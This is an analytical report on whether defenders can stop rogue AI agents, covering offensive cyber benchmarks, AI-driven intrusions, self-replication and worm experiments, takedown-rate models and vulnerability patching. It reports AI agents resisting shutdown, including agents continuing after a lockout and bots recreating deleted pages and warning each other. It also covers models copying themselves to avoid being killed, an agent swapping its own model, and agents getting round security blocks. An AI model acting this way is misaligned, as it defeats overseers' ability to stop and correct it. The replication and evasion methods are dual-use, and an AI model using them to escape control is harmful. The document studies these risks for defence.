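On easy cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the two closed models at less than a sixth of the cost per case. Only about one in nine of the benchmark's cases is hard, so the figures for hard cases are noisy.

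None of the models came close to taking everything, even on the easy cases, where GLM-5.1 scored 32.9 per cent, MiniMax-M2.7 13.2 per cent and Kimi K2.6 6.5 per cent. Even an easy target requires some minimum ability, which some models lack, and being cheap does not make up for that.

The weaker model was much worse at repair than at theft. Huang and colleagues asked the models to fix 94 contracts, and counted a fix only if it blocked the original theft and left past legitimate transactions working. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 7.4 per cent. DeepSeek's fixes blocked the theft slightly more often than GPT-5.5's, but they usually broke the contract for honest users. On this evidence, using a cheap model hurts a defender more than a thief.

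Evaluators found that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, according to a commentary published by Lawfare.

Attackers' choice of models is better evidence than benchmarks that weaker models can be dangerous. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an open-source tool that lets a language model carry out most of an intrusion after a person has set the objective. ARTEX also works with frontier models, but attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable enough, cost little and rarely refused. Since August 2026, attackers have used ARTEX against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors around the world. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it to run complex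 attacks.

In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which gave them a route into more than 2,250 other organisations. The FBI says the tool excels at attacking peripheral systems that receive less attention than an organisation's main services.

These attacks had human sponsors, so they were not the work of rogue agents, and the FBI does not give a failure rate or say which model each campaign used. But they suggest that by the autumn of 2026 cheap models were already capable enough to steal data from neglected systems.

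Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations relied on "attacker scarcity" for protection. Experts rarely attack a software company with 50 employees because they have more valuable targets. Such a company may always have been easy to break into. If so, cheap agents can make it unsafe without getting any better at breaking in, because there are now enough of them to attack small companies too. Irregular sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the ARTEX attacks fit it well.

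### Soft spots in careful organisations

Hard and soft describe individual systems better than whole organisations. If an organisation has several possible ways in, with thresholds *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, the threshold for getting in at all is the lowest of them:

*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

Strengthening the best-protected system does not change *T*. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems that outsiders can reach, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being poorly protected. The chance that at least one is poorly protected is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

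AISI reported that its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its research platform for mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that had let malicious users impersonate others. A configuration error in the Zero Energy network also gave models more access at the start than AISI intended, even though a security company had helped to build the network and experts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design.

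An agent that breaks in through a weak point may still be unable to reach anything valuable. A well-run organisation separates its systems so that an intruder who enters one cannot easily reach the others. The backup-service case shows what can happen when systems or organisations trust each other too much. When systems are well separated, an agent needs more skill after the first break-in, so a frontier system's lead matters again.

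### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones, a test network, has no active defenders or alarms, so AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The network's designers also built in a route to the goal, and the model starts inside the network.

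Alarms could make these attacks much less likely to succeed. As a rough calculation, if each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance that somebody would notice and remove the intruder, the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that finishes the unwatched network 60 per cent of the time would then finish about 12 per cent of the time, and Kimi K3's success rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

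An agent with a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a network would still be dangerous if it could try others. Against 100 similar networks, it would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent and that defenders don't warn each other after the first one. AISI estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so if Kimi K3 cost about the same, 100 runs would cost about $4,600.

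Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI systems responded to what it detected. According to Help Net Security, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

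A simulation without defenders therefore exaggerates what a model could do to a bank, which has people watching its network around the clock, but the lack of defenders is realistic for a doctor's practice, which may have nobody watching. For small organisations, the larger gap is that the models started with access that a real agent would have to obtain. The ARTEX intrusions show that attackers with cheap models can obtain it. The FBI says the tool is noisy enough to trigger alerts but so fast that defenders have little time to act on them. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

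### Tooling around a weaker model

Comparisons between models can also mislead because an attacker uses a model together with software that directs it, checks its work and gives it other programs to use. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive capability is a property of this whole system, and that restricting access to the strongest models is necessary but not sufficient.

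One case study tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, on a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. With the full set of tools, the system found all nine in about four minutes. Without the handmade components, the model identified two of the flawed lines but could not trigger any of the flaws.

This result is good evidence that a high score can come from the tooling, but poor evidence that tooling turns a weak model into a capable attacker, because conventional analysis software accounted for nearly all of the score. Another component also found the only flaw credited to the model. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they refined the tooling over five versions against the same nine flaws.

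They also cite stronger evidence from AgentFlow, an experiment by another group. The same model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on its tooling. AgentFlow then searched automatically for better tooling for an open-weight model and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The work used 192 graphics chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $65,000, far more than a rogue agent could fund with the $109 profit from the smart-contract scan.

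Building good tooling takes expertise, so restricting frontier models may still hold back the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues accept that their own tooling took months of skilled work, but argue that the state groups and organised criminals whom policymakers worry about already have experts, and that anyone can use tooling once somebody publishes it.

A rogue agent has no staff of experts, so only the second point applies to it. ARTEX supports that point. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies were still circulating in November, so an agent running on a weak model would not have to invent such a system itself.

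It is less clear how much tooling can help a weak model against hard targets. Private tooling took one model from none of the ExploitBench flaws to two, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview. AgentFlow suggests that much more is possible with a large computing budget. The two cases differ in model, task and spending, so they don't settle the question.

### Anthropic's forecast

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. If "widely available" includes closed models that the public can use, this happened early. A second developer soon came close to Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues cite AISI's test of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.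 By August, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and in September GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

AISI and CAISI tested these models with the public versions' safeguards switched off. A rogue agent that buys access to a closed model can use it only for what the safeguards allow, so the forecast matters more for open-weight models.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they should have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, had not reached it on ExploitBench. In October, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model matched closed models from March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score on a general index doesn't show that it can match Mythos Preview on hard flaws, since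 Kimi K3 was also only about three months behind in general when it failed to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws.

The forecast's deadline for open-weight models is May 2027. That date matters much less for weakly defended networks, because Kimi K3 already completed an attack on one in July.

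## Surviving attempts at shutdown

An agent that breaks into a weakly defended computer can run a copy of itself there. To shut the agent down, defenders then have to remove every copy while the remaining copies keep making more. The agent survives if it makes copies faster than defenders can remove them.

Let *b* be the number of new copies that each running copy makes per day, and *r* the takedown rate, the share of running copies that defenders remove per day. A population of *N* copies gains *bN* copies and loses *rN* copies each day, so

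d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *r*)*N*

and after *t* days a population that began with *N*₀ copies has

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^((*b* − *r*)*t*)

If *b* is greater than *r*, the population doubles every 0.69/(*b* − *r*) days. If *r* is greater, it halves every 0.69/(*r* − *b*) days.

| New copies per copy per day | Share removed per day | Result | 100 copies after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Doubles in about 7 days | About 1,640 |
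| 0.3 | 0.3 | Stays level | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Halves in about 7 days | About 6 |

The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it. Epidemiologists apply the same test to infectious diseases. If each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day and defenders remove a fifth of the copies each day, a copy runs for five days on average and makes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 new ones, so the population grows.

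The agent's capability *a* and the capability *d* of the defenders' best system matter only if they change one of the two rates in the condition. The copying rate depends on how many suitable machines the agent can find, how often its attempts succeed, and how long each copy takes to set up. An agent that rents its machines also needs money. The takedown rate depends on how soon someone notices a copy, whether they can access the machine, and whether the copy comes back after a clean-up.

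Real populations differ from the formula in two ways. First, a small population can die out by chance. With a copying rate *b* of 0.3 and a removal rate *r* of 0.2, the chance of dying out is two-thirds (*r*/*b*) for a population that starts with one copy, but only about 2 per cent for one that starts with ten, so early removal is far more effective than late removal. Second, growth slows as suitable machines run out. If there are *K* suitable machines and copying slows in proportion to the share already taken, the population levels off at *K*(1 − *r*/*b*), which is a third of the machines in this example. Defenders reduce *K* if they also fix the flaw on each machine they clean.

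### Copying onto easy targets

In a May 2026 study of self-replication, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research measured part of the copying rate. They put an agent on one server and told it, in a single prompt, to break into a second server and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software that runs it as an agent. The agent received no further help. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

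| Model doing the copying | Weights | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |

In a harder version, the new copy also had to start its own attack, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed this in 6 per cent of runs. All the rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was only 7 per cent, but refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model.

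Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own parameters and so could not copy itself. It installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An agent that spread this way would leave behind a weaker model, which would succeed 19 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Opus 4.6. The closed models' results are more useful as a forecast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later.

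Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had more trouble producing a working copy than breaking in. It gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after break-in to the model running out of context or to file transfers timing out. Better software around the model might fix both problems.

Copies can also make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. It made the three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. This was one demonstration, so the success rate of such chains is unknown.

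Air and colleagues made the targets easy on purpose. Each had a single simple flaw, no protective software, and login details for the whole machine stored where the flaw exposed them. The prompt also told the agent where the target was. Outside a laboratory, the agent would have to find vulnerable servers with a powerful enough graphics chip. Few servers on the internet have one, and Air and colleagues think finding those that do is probably the main bottleneck.

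A copy that succeeds in 6 per cent of its attempts needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one new copy. Each successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, though a copy that occupies an expensive chip may attract attention sooner. Even the weakest agent that completed the task would therefore have plenty of time to replace itself before being detected, if it had a steady supply of similar targets.

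### A worm that keeps trying

An agent needs fewer powerful machines if its copies can share them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm built this way at the University of Toronto and released in an isolated network, where 33 virtual machines stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Copies on machines with a suitable graphics chip ran their own language model, and the other copies sent their prompts to them. The model was an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip.

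In each of 15 runs, one agent had seven days to spread without human help. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and put working copies on 20.4, or 62 per cent. The copies reached up to seven generations. Unlike the WannaCry worm, which a single patch could stop, the agent worked out an attack for each machine. It could also use public warnings about flaws discovered after the model's training ended. On three machines with such flaws, 41 of 67 takeover attempts succeeded.

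Only 44 per cent of single attempts gained administrator access. About two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, after the agent had correctly identified the flaw and chosen a suitable method. The group did much better than individual copies because a machine that resisted one copy faced others later, each with a fresh line of reasoning, and the copies shared what they had learned. Repeated attempts on the same machine were not independent, however, because some targets were too hard for this model no matter how often it tried. If the attempts had been independent, three of them would have succeeded at least once 82 per cent of the time, and nearly every machine would have been compromised within the week. On average, about ten were not.

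Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure, because copies can redirect their questions when a machine disappears and can break into a cleaned machine again. Their main experiments did not test this fully. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having graphics chips, and a shared pool of the researchers' own chips did the reasoning for every copy. In a separate test with real chips, the worm set up its own model in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. Defenders might disable the rest of the worm by finding the few machines that did the reasoning and cutting off any outside the network.

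The worm also relied on expert help that a rogue agent would lack. Guan and colleagues wrote the tools that copy it because the model made too many mistakes when it did the copying itself. Those tools partly explain why 88 per cent of successful break-ins led to a working copy. The researchers have not released the worm.

Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment measured copying but not survival against takedowns. As a rough estimate of *b*, if the number of copies had risen in a straight line from one to 21 over the week, about 11 would have been running on average, and each would have made about 0.26 new copies a day. Growth slowed towards the end, so the true rate was probably a little lower. Defenders who removed each copy within four days would roughly have kept pace, though they would have had to act faster at the start, when one copy had 33 machines it could spread to.

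### Slow copies on small devices

Graphics chips may not remain a bottleneck. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small open-weight models might soon spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic's researchers connected 15 inexpensive boxes and ran one fairly large model across them. Anthropic expects that if small models keep improving at the same rate, one that fits on such devices will be able to replicate by the end of 2026.

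Anthropic's warning about self-replicating AI came from a test on devices that the researchers had left unlocked. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle of finding a device, getting in and starting a copy. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Anthropic's post at length, adds that GLM-5.2 reached all eight test devices in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on those devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on them. Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

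The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. If they read text as slowly as they wrote it, a single attempt that used the full 2.5 million tokens AISI allowed on its narrow cyber tasks would take more than two months. Anthropic expected such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but it could still spread faster than defenders remove it. If a population doubles every three days when nobody interferes, each copy makes about 0.23 new copies a day, and defenders would have to remove each copy within about four days to stop the growth. Few people check their television box for intruders that often. Criminals have already exploited this neglect without AI. In 2025, Cybernews reported on Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices.

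### Which earlier assessments still hold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible for AI agents, and listed identity checks among the problems they had not solved. Part of the evidence at the time came from RepliBench, a set of AISI tests that splits replication into separate tasks. One task tests whether an agent can set up copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same. Another tests whether the agent can keep control of a group of machines. The tests run in a closed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment companies.

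Success on tests of the separate tasks involved in replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. But an agent can do well on average and still fail to replicate, because it has to complete every task. With a 60 per cent chance at each of five tasks, it would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that any agent could replicate itself from start to finish.

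Experiments in 2026 removed that doubt, at least for easy targets. Open-weight models broke into a machine, installed themselves on it and attacked the next one without human help. The experiments did not test identity checks, which remain an obstacle for an agent that wants to rent a server or open an account. But these checks matter much less than they seemed to, because an agent running on machines it has broken into never has to pass one.

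The judgement about sustained operation has held up better. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and no agent faced defenders who were trying to remove it. The worm also had software its designers had built for the purpose.

It is also unclear whether agents would try to survive. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests up to 2025. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when prompts told them, for instance, to avoid being killed. This is limited evidence about rogue agents, since the models were roughly doing what the prompt asked, but somebody may well give an agent such a prompt. In February 2026 the developers of a platform called Conway claimed to have built an AI that could pay for itself, reproduce and evolve without people, according to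 Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, an article on a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Ben Hayum, the study's author, warns that an agent might seek to survive because its task never ends, or because it concludes that it can best finish the job by staying in operation. He considers the agents of February too limited to succeed, but says that agents have improved considerably since then.

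### Agents that carried on in 2026

Several agents kept operating in 2026 after someone outside the company that developed them tried to stop them. The best-documented are the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which locked them out on 13 July. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued there until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting them down. They earned no money and bought no computing power, and OpenAI could stop them because they were running on its machines.

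A German-language wiki for programmers had a similar problem but less power to solve it. Starting in May, agents that appeared to come from OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits there and used the site as a message board. When the moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backup pages, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*. One warned the others that the deletions were proceeding in alphabetical order. Deleting pages could not remove the agents, because they were running elsewhere. OpenAI said it could not respond to the findings without seeing the researchers' report.

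Outsiders also found agents that their operators had not reported. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet on Tencent's cloud that tried to bypass a mapping service's protections, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Volunteers discovered the fleet, and Tencent then confirmed that it came from tests of other companies' models. Defenders cannot take down such agents until somebody notices them.

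The agent that resisted active defences for the longest time had a human operator, who checked on it only occasionally. It ran on DeepSeek Flash and spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that the company hosted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. When security software blocked one of its attempts, the agent changed its approach without direction, and when the software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement. Malbear Labs, the security company that reported the attack, learned of it because the attacker had left a working directory open to the internet. Malbear's account relies partly on the agent's own reports, and it is unclear whether any victim confirmed them.

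The persistence condition describes an agent that installs its own model on a machine outside its operator's control and keeps it there. None of these agents is known to have done this.

### How a lead could raise the takedown rate

Defenders with a more capable AI system could find copies sooner. Air and colleagues point out that replication leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of graphics chips. These traces are hard to interpret because legitimate AI work leaves them too, and the copies in the study transferred files in several different ways. A more capable system should distinguish replication from legitimate work more accurately, and it can do so at night and across thousands of machines. It could also work out how a copy got in and close the gap, so that the machine isn't compromised the same way again after it is cleaned.

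AI agents are currently fairly easy to detect on systems that someone is monitoring. Google's threat analysts found that the agent tools attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier.

A lead helps defenders most when many copies depend on something that one company controls. The same Google analysts describe a group of hijacked computers that used stolen credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours, until somebody revoked the credentials and cut off every machine at once. A rogue agent that relies on a closed model has the same weakness, unless it can switch models. Some agents might be able to. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*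 (Collins, 2026) reports that Irregular observed an agent replace its own underlying model without instruction. Copies that each run an open-weight model don't share this dependency.

When defenders have to reach a rogue agent's copies one machine at a time, much of the delay may have nothing to do with skill. Suppose a copy survives for five days on average, because defenders take one day to find it and four to get permission from the machine's owner. If it makes 0.3 new copies a day, it leaves 1.5 successors. Instant detection would shorten its life to four days and leave 1.2 successors, so the population would still grow. If detection still took one day but permission also took one day, the copy would last two days and leave 0.6 successors, and the population would die out.

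Neglected machines make a rogue agent harder to shut down. Suppose defenders remove copies instantly from nine machines in ten, but copies on the tenth run for 60 days because nobody responds. If copies land on machines at random, the average copy runs for six days and leaves 1.8 successors. No improvement on the other nine machines can bring that number below one. Defenders would have to remove copies from the tenth sooner or keep the agent out of it.

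Defenders often have no right to remove a rogue agent from somebody else's computer. In many countries, breaking into a computer is a crime even if the purpose is to clean it. Police can ask a court for permission, but that takes time, and the machine may be in another country. The researcher who activated WannaCry's kill switch did not need access to any infected computer, but this was because of a flaw in the worm's design, and defenders cannot count on the next worm having the same flaw.

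The usual legal remedy is to go after whoever deployed the software. ITWeb argues that this stops working when an agent pays for itself and copies itself, because there is then no operator to punish. It adds that no regulation in force addresses such an agent. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, the CNAS study recommends new laws to strengthen identity checks, cyber security and payment systems. It also recommends holding the people who develop and release such agents liable for the harm the agents do. Liability might make people more careful about releasing agents, but it would not give anyone the authority to remove a copy already running on a stranger's television box.

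## Whether defenders can use their head start in time

Cleaning up after a rogue agent is slow, so defenders would do better to fix the weaknesses it needs before it can use them. Premise 2 was that defenders use their best systems where attacks happen, and do so in time. The defenders' window is the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its arrival in models that rogue agents can run. For agents that depend on open-weight models, the measured lag suggests a window of roughly three to seven months.

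### From the critical period to the adaptation buffer

Pilz and colleagues called this interval the "critical period" in 2023, but were inconsistent about when it starts. In one passage it starts when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, and in their conclusion it starts when the developer discloses it. Suppose a company discovers a capability in January and announces it in March, and open-weight models match it in June. The company has five months to prepare, but a hospital has only three. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to set up ways for leading developers to share what they find, which would give everyone else more of the five months.

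In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) shifted attention to how society uses the time. They argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore proposed reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. In the notation used earlier, this means raising the danger threshold *T* without changing the agent's capability *a*.

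In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She suggests lengthening this period by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, or by forecasting the capability earlier, since defenders can start work before any AI model has it.

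Toner also responds to people who think a lead at the frontier is enough because, for example, a GPT-6-level system could defend against GPT-5-level attacks. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a larger effort. Many of the measures she suggests need no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large attack and stockpiling protective equipment against an epidemic.

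Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is "much less sanguine" about adapting to AI systems that escape control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans. That concern applies less to a rogue agent that is weaker than the defenders' systems. An agent running an open-weight model would probably attack the same neglected computers as a criminal using that model, and the same repairs would stop both. The concern applies fully to an agent that escapes with a company's newest model, because defenders then have no head start.

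### How much repair fits into the window

A simple model shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose that many systems share a weakness, and that each exposed system has the same chance of repair every month. If the average repair time is τ and the window lasts *W*, the share of systems still exposed when the window closes is

*S* = e^(−*W*/τ)

With an average repair time of six months, the results are:

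| Length of the window | Share still exposed |
|---|---|
| 10 months, the longest lag AISI found on cyber tasks in 2025 | 19% |
| 7 months, the upper end of AISI's July 2026 estimate | 31% |
| 4 months, the lower end of that estimate | 51% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of the window to the average repair time, so halving the repair time reduces exposure as much as doubling the window. Defenders with a four-month window would have to cut their average repair time from six months to 2.4 to get exposure back down to 19 per cent. Forecasting can also lengthen the window. If defenders start three months before the capability appears, a four-month window becomes seven months, and exposure falls from 51 to 31 per cent.

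However, six months is an assumption. The best recent evidence about repair comes from a project that aimed to use a head start.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers.

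According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's partners in the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them are rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners.

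Fixes have come much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the survey covered 33 organisations and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, about 7 per cent of the number of flaws. If each patch closed exactly one critical or high-severity flaw, about 72 per cent of those flaws would still be open. But one patch can close several flaws, and it is unclear whether the patch count runs to July, like most of the flaw count, or to October.

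Two snapshots of Anthropic's public dashboard show the change over time for open-source software. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's separate public ledger, which includes findings that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone.

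| Count | Date | Flaws | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners and Anthropic's own scanning | October 2026 | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 1,596 in 281 projects | 97 | 6% |
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |
| All findings in Anthropic's ledger | 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

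The ledger gives the bleakest picture. VulnCheck calculates that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. Its total of 217 fixes is almost certainly an undercount, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 on the same date. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The company sells information about software flaws and has been sceptical of Glasswing from the beginning. The dashboard is the better guide to how fast maintainers respond, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about.

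Outsiders cannot check most of this. In a June blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details.

Some of the reports may be wrong and need no fix. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. If half of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard were also wrong, the share of real flaws fixed would be about 25 per cent instead of 12. Half is probably too high, because Anthropic says that people review the flaws on the dashboard before it reports them, whereas the curl reports came from a newer scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Every false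 report uses up time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But few attackers could use a model like Mythos Preview during those months, so one would expect a low number during the defenders' head start even if the danger was real. The ledger's count of duplicates, flaws that somebody else had already found, rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Other people are evidently finding many of the same flaws, and some may not report them.

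### Putting real repair times into the model

The two snapshots of the dashboard allow a rough estimate of the repair time. In the 164 days between them, Anthropic learned of 532 more patches, and the number of open flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If the rise was steady, about 2,980 flaws were open on average, and maintainers fixed about 3.3 per cent of them each month. At that rate, an average repair would take about 30 months.

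Well-staffed developers are much faster. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, says that developers fixed 96.9 per cent of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline or, in some cases, a short extension. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite this figure to show that delays in writing fixes are not the reason most systems are exposed. Under the simple model, the figure implies an average repair time of about 26 days.

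| Average repair time | Exposed after 10 months | After 7 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days (flaws that Project Zero reported) | Almost none | Almost none | 1% |
| 6 months (assumed) | 19% | 31% | 51% |
| 30 months (open-source flaws that Anthropic reported) | 72% | 79% | 88% |

The 30-month figure is probably too high, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about and many of the open reports were recent. Even if maintainers were three times as fast, averaging ten months, a four-month window would still leave 67 per cent of the flaws open. The 26-day figure is too low for software in general, because many of the products that Project Zero examines are made by large companies with paid security teams. These companies also receive far fewer reports at a time than the maintainers in Anthropic's project.

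The contrast suggests that repair depends more on how many people are available to check and write fixes than on the ability to find flaws. If so, a stronger model that only found flaws faster would lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. A model that also wrote reliable fixes could shorten it, but someone would still have to trust each fix enough to release it.

### Where the model is too simple

Both of the measured repair times end when a developer releases a fix, but a hospital is safe only after installing it. Suppose the average of six months consists of three months to write the fix and three to install it. The share still exposed is then (1 + 2*W*/τ)e^(−2*W*/τ), which gives 62 per cent after four months, compared with 51 per cent in the simple version. The two-step share is higher for short windows because nobody can install a fix before it exists. After ten months it is 15 per cent,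 slightly lower than in the simple version.

The model also assumes that somebody will repair every system eventually. Murphy and Stone give the counterexample of Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in software that protects internet connections. The fix was simple and many users installed it quickly, but the same software was inside industrial equipment and network devices, whose owners had to wait for each manufacturer to issue its own update. Those updates took weeks, and they never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business. If 10 per cent of systems never get repaired, exposure after ten months is 27 per cent rather than 19, and it stays above 10 per cent however long the window is.

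A more basic problem is that the defenders' window applies only to flaws that weaker models cannot yet find. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and turning it into an attack takes much less skill than finding the flaw. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the fixes for a newly disclosed flaw and produce a working attack. One of the two writers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help him exploit several serious flaws within hours, using public information. Both models are now very old, so rogue agents already have enough ability to exploit flaws with a published fix, and defenders have no window left. The risk from these flaws depends mainly on how long owners take to install the fix.

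The same applies to a flaw that becomes public before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic describes the software industry's convention as disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. At the repair rate estimated from the dashboard, about nine in ten flaws would still be open after 90 days. The deadline puts useful pressure on developers, and Project Zero's results suggest that large companies respond to it. But a volunteer with 50 reports in the queue may not fix them all in time, and a weak agent could then learn from the disclosures about flaws it could not have found by itself.

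### Organisations without the lead

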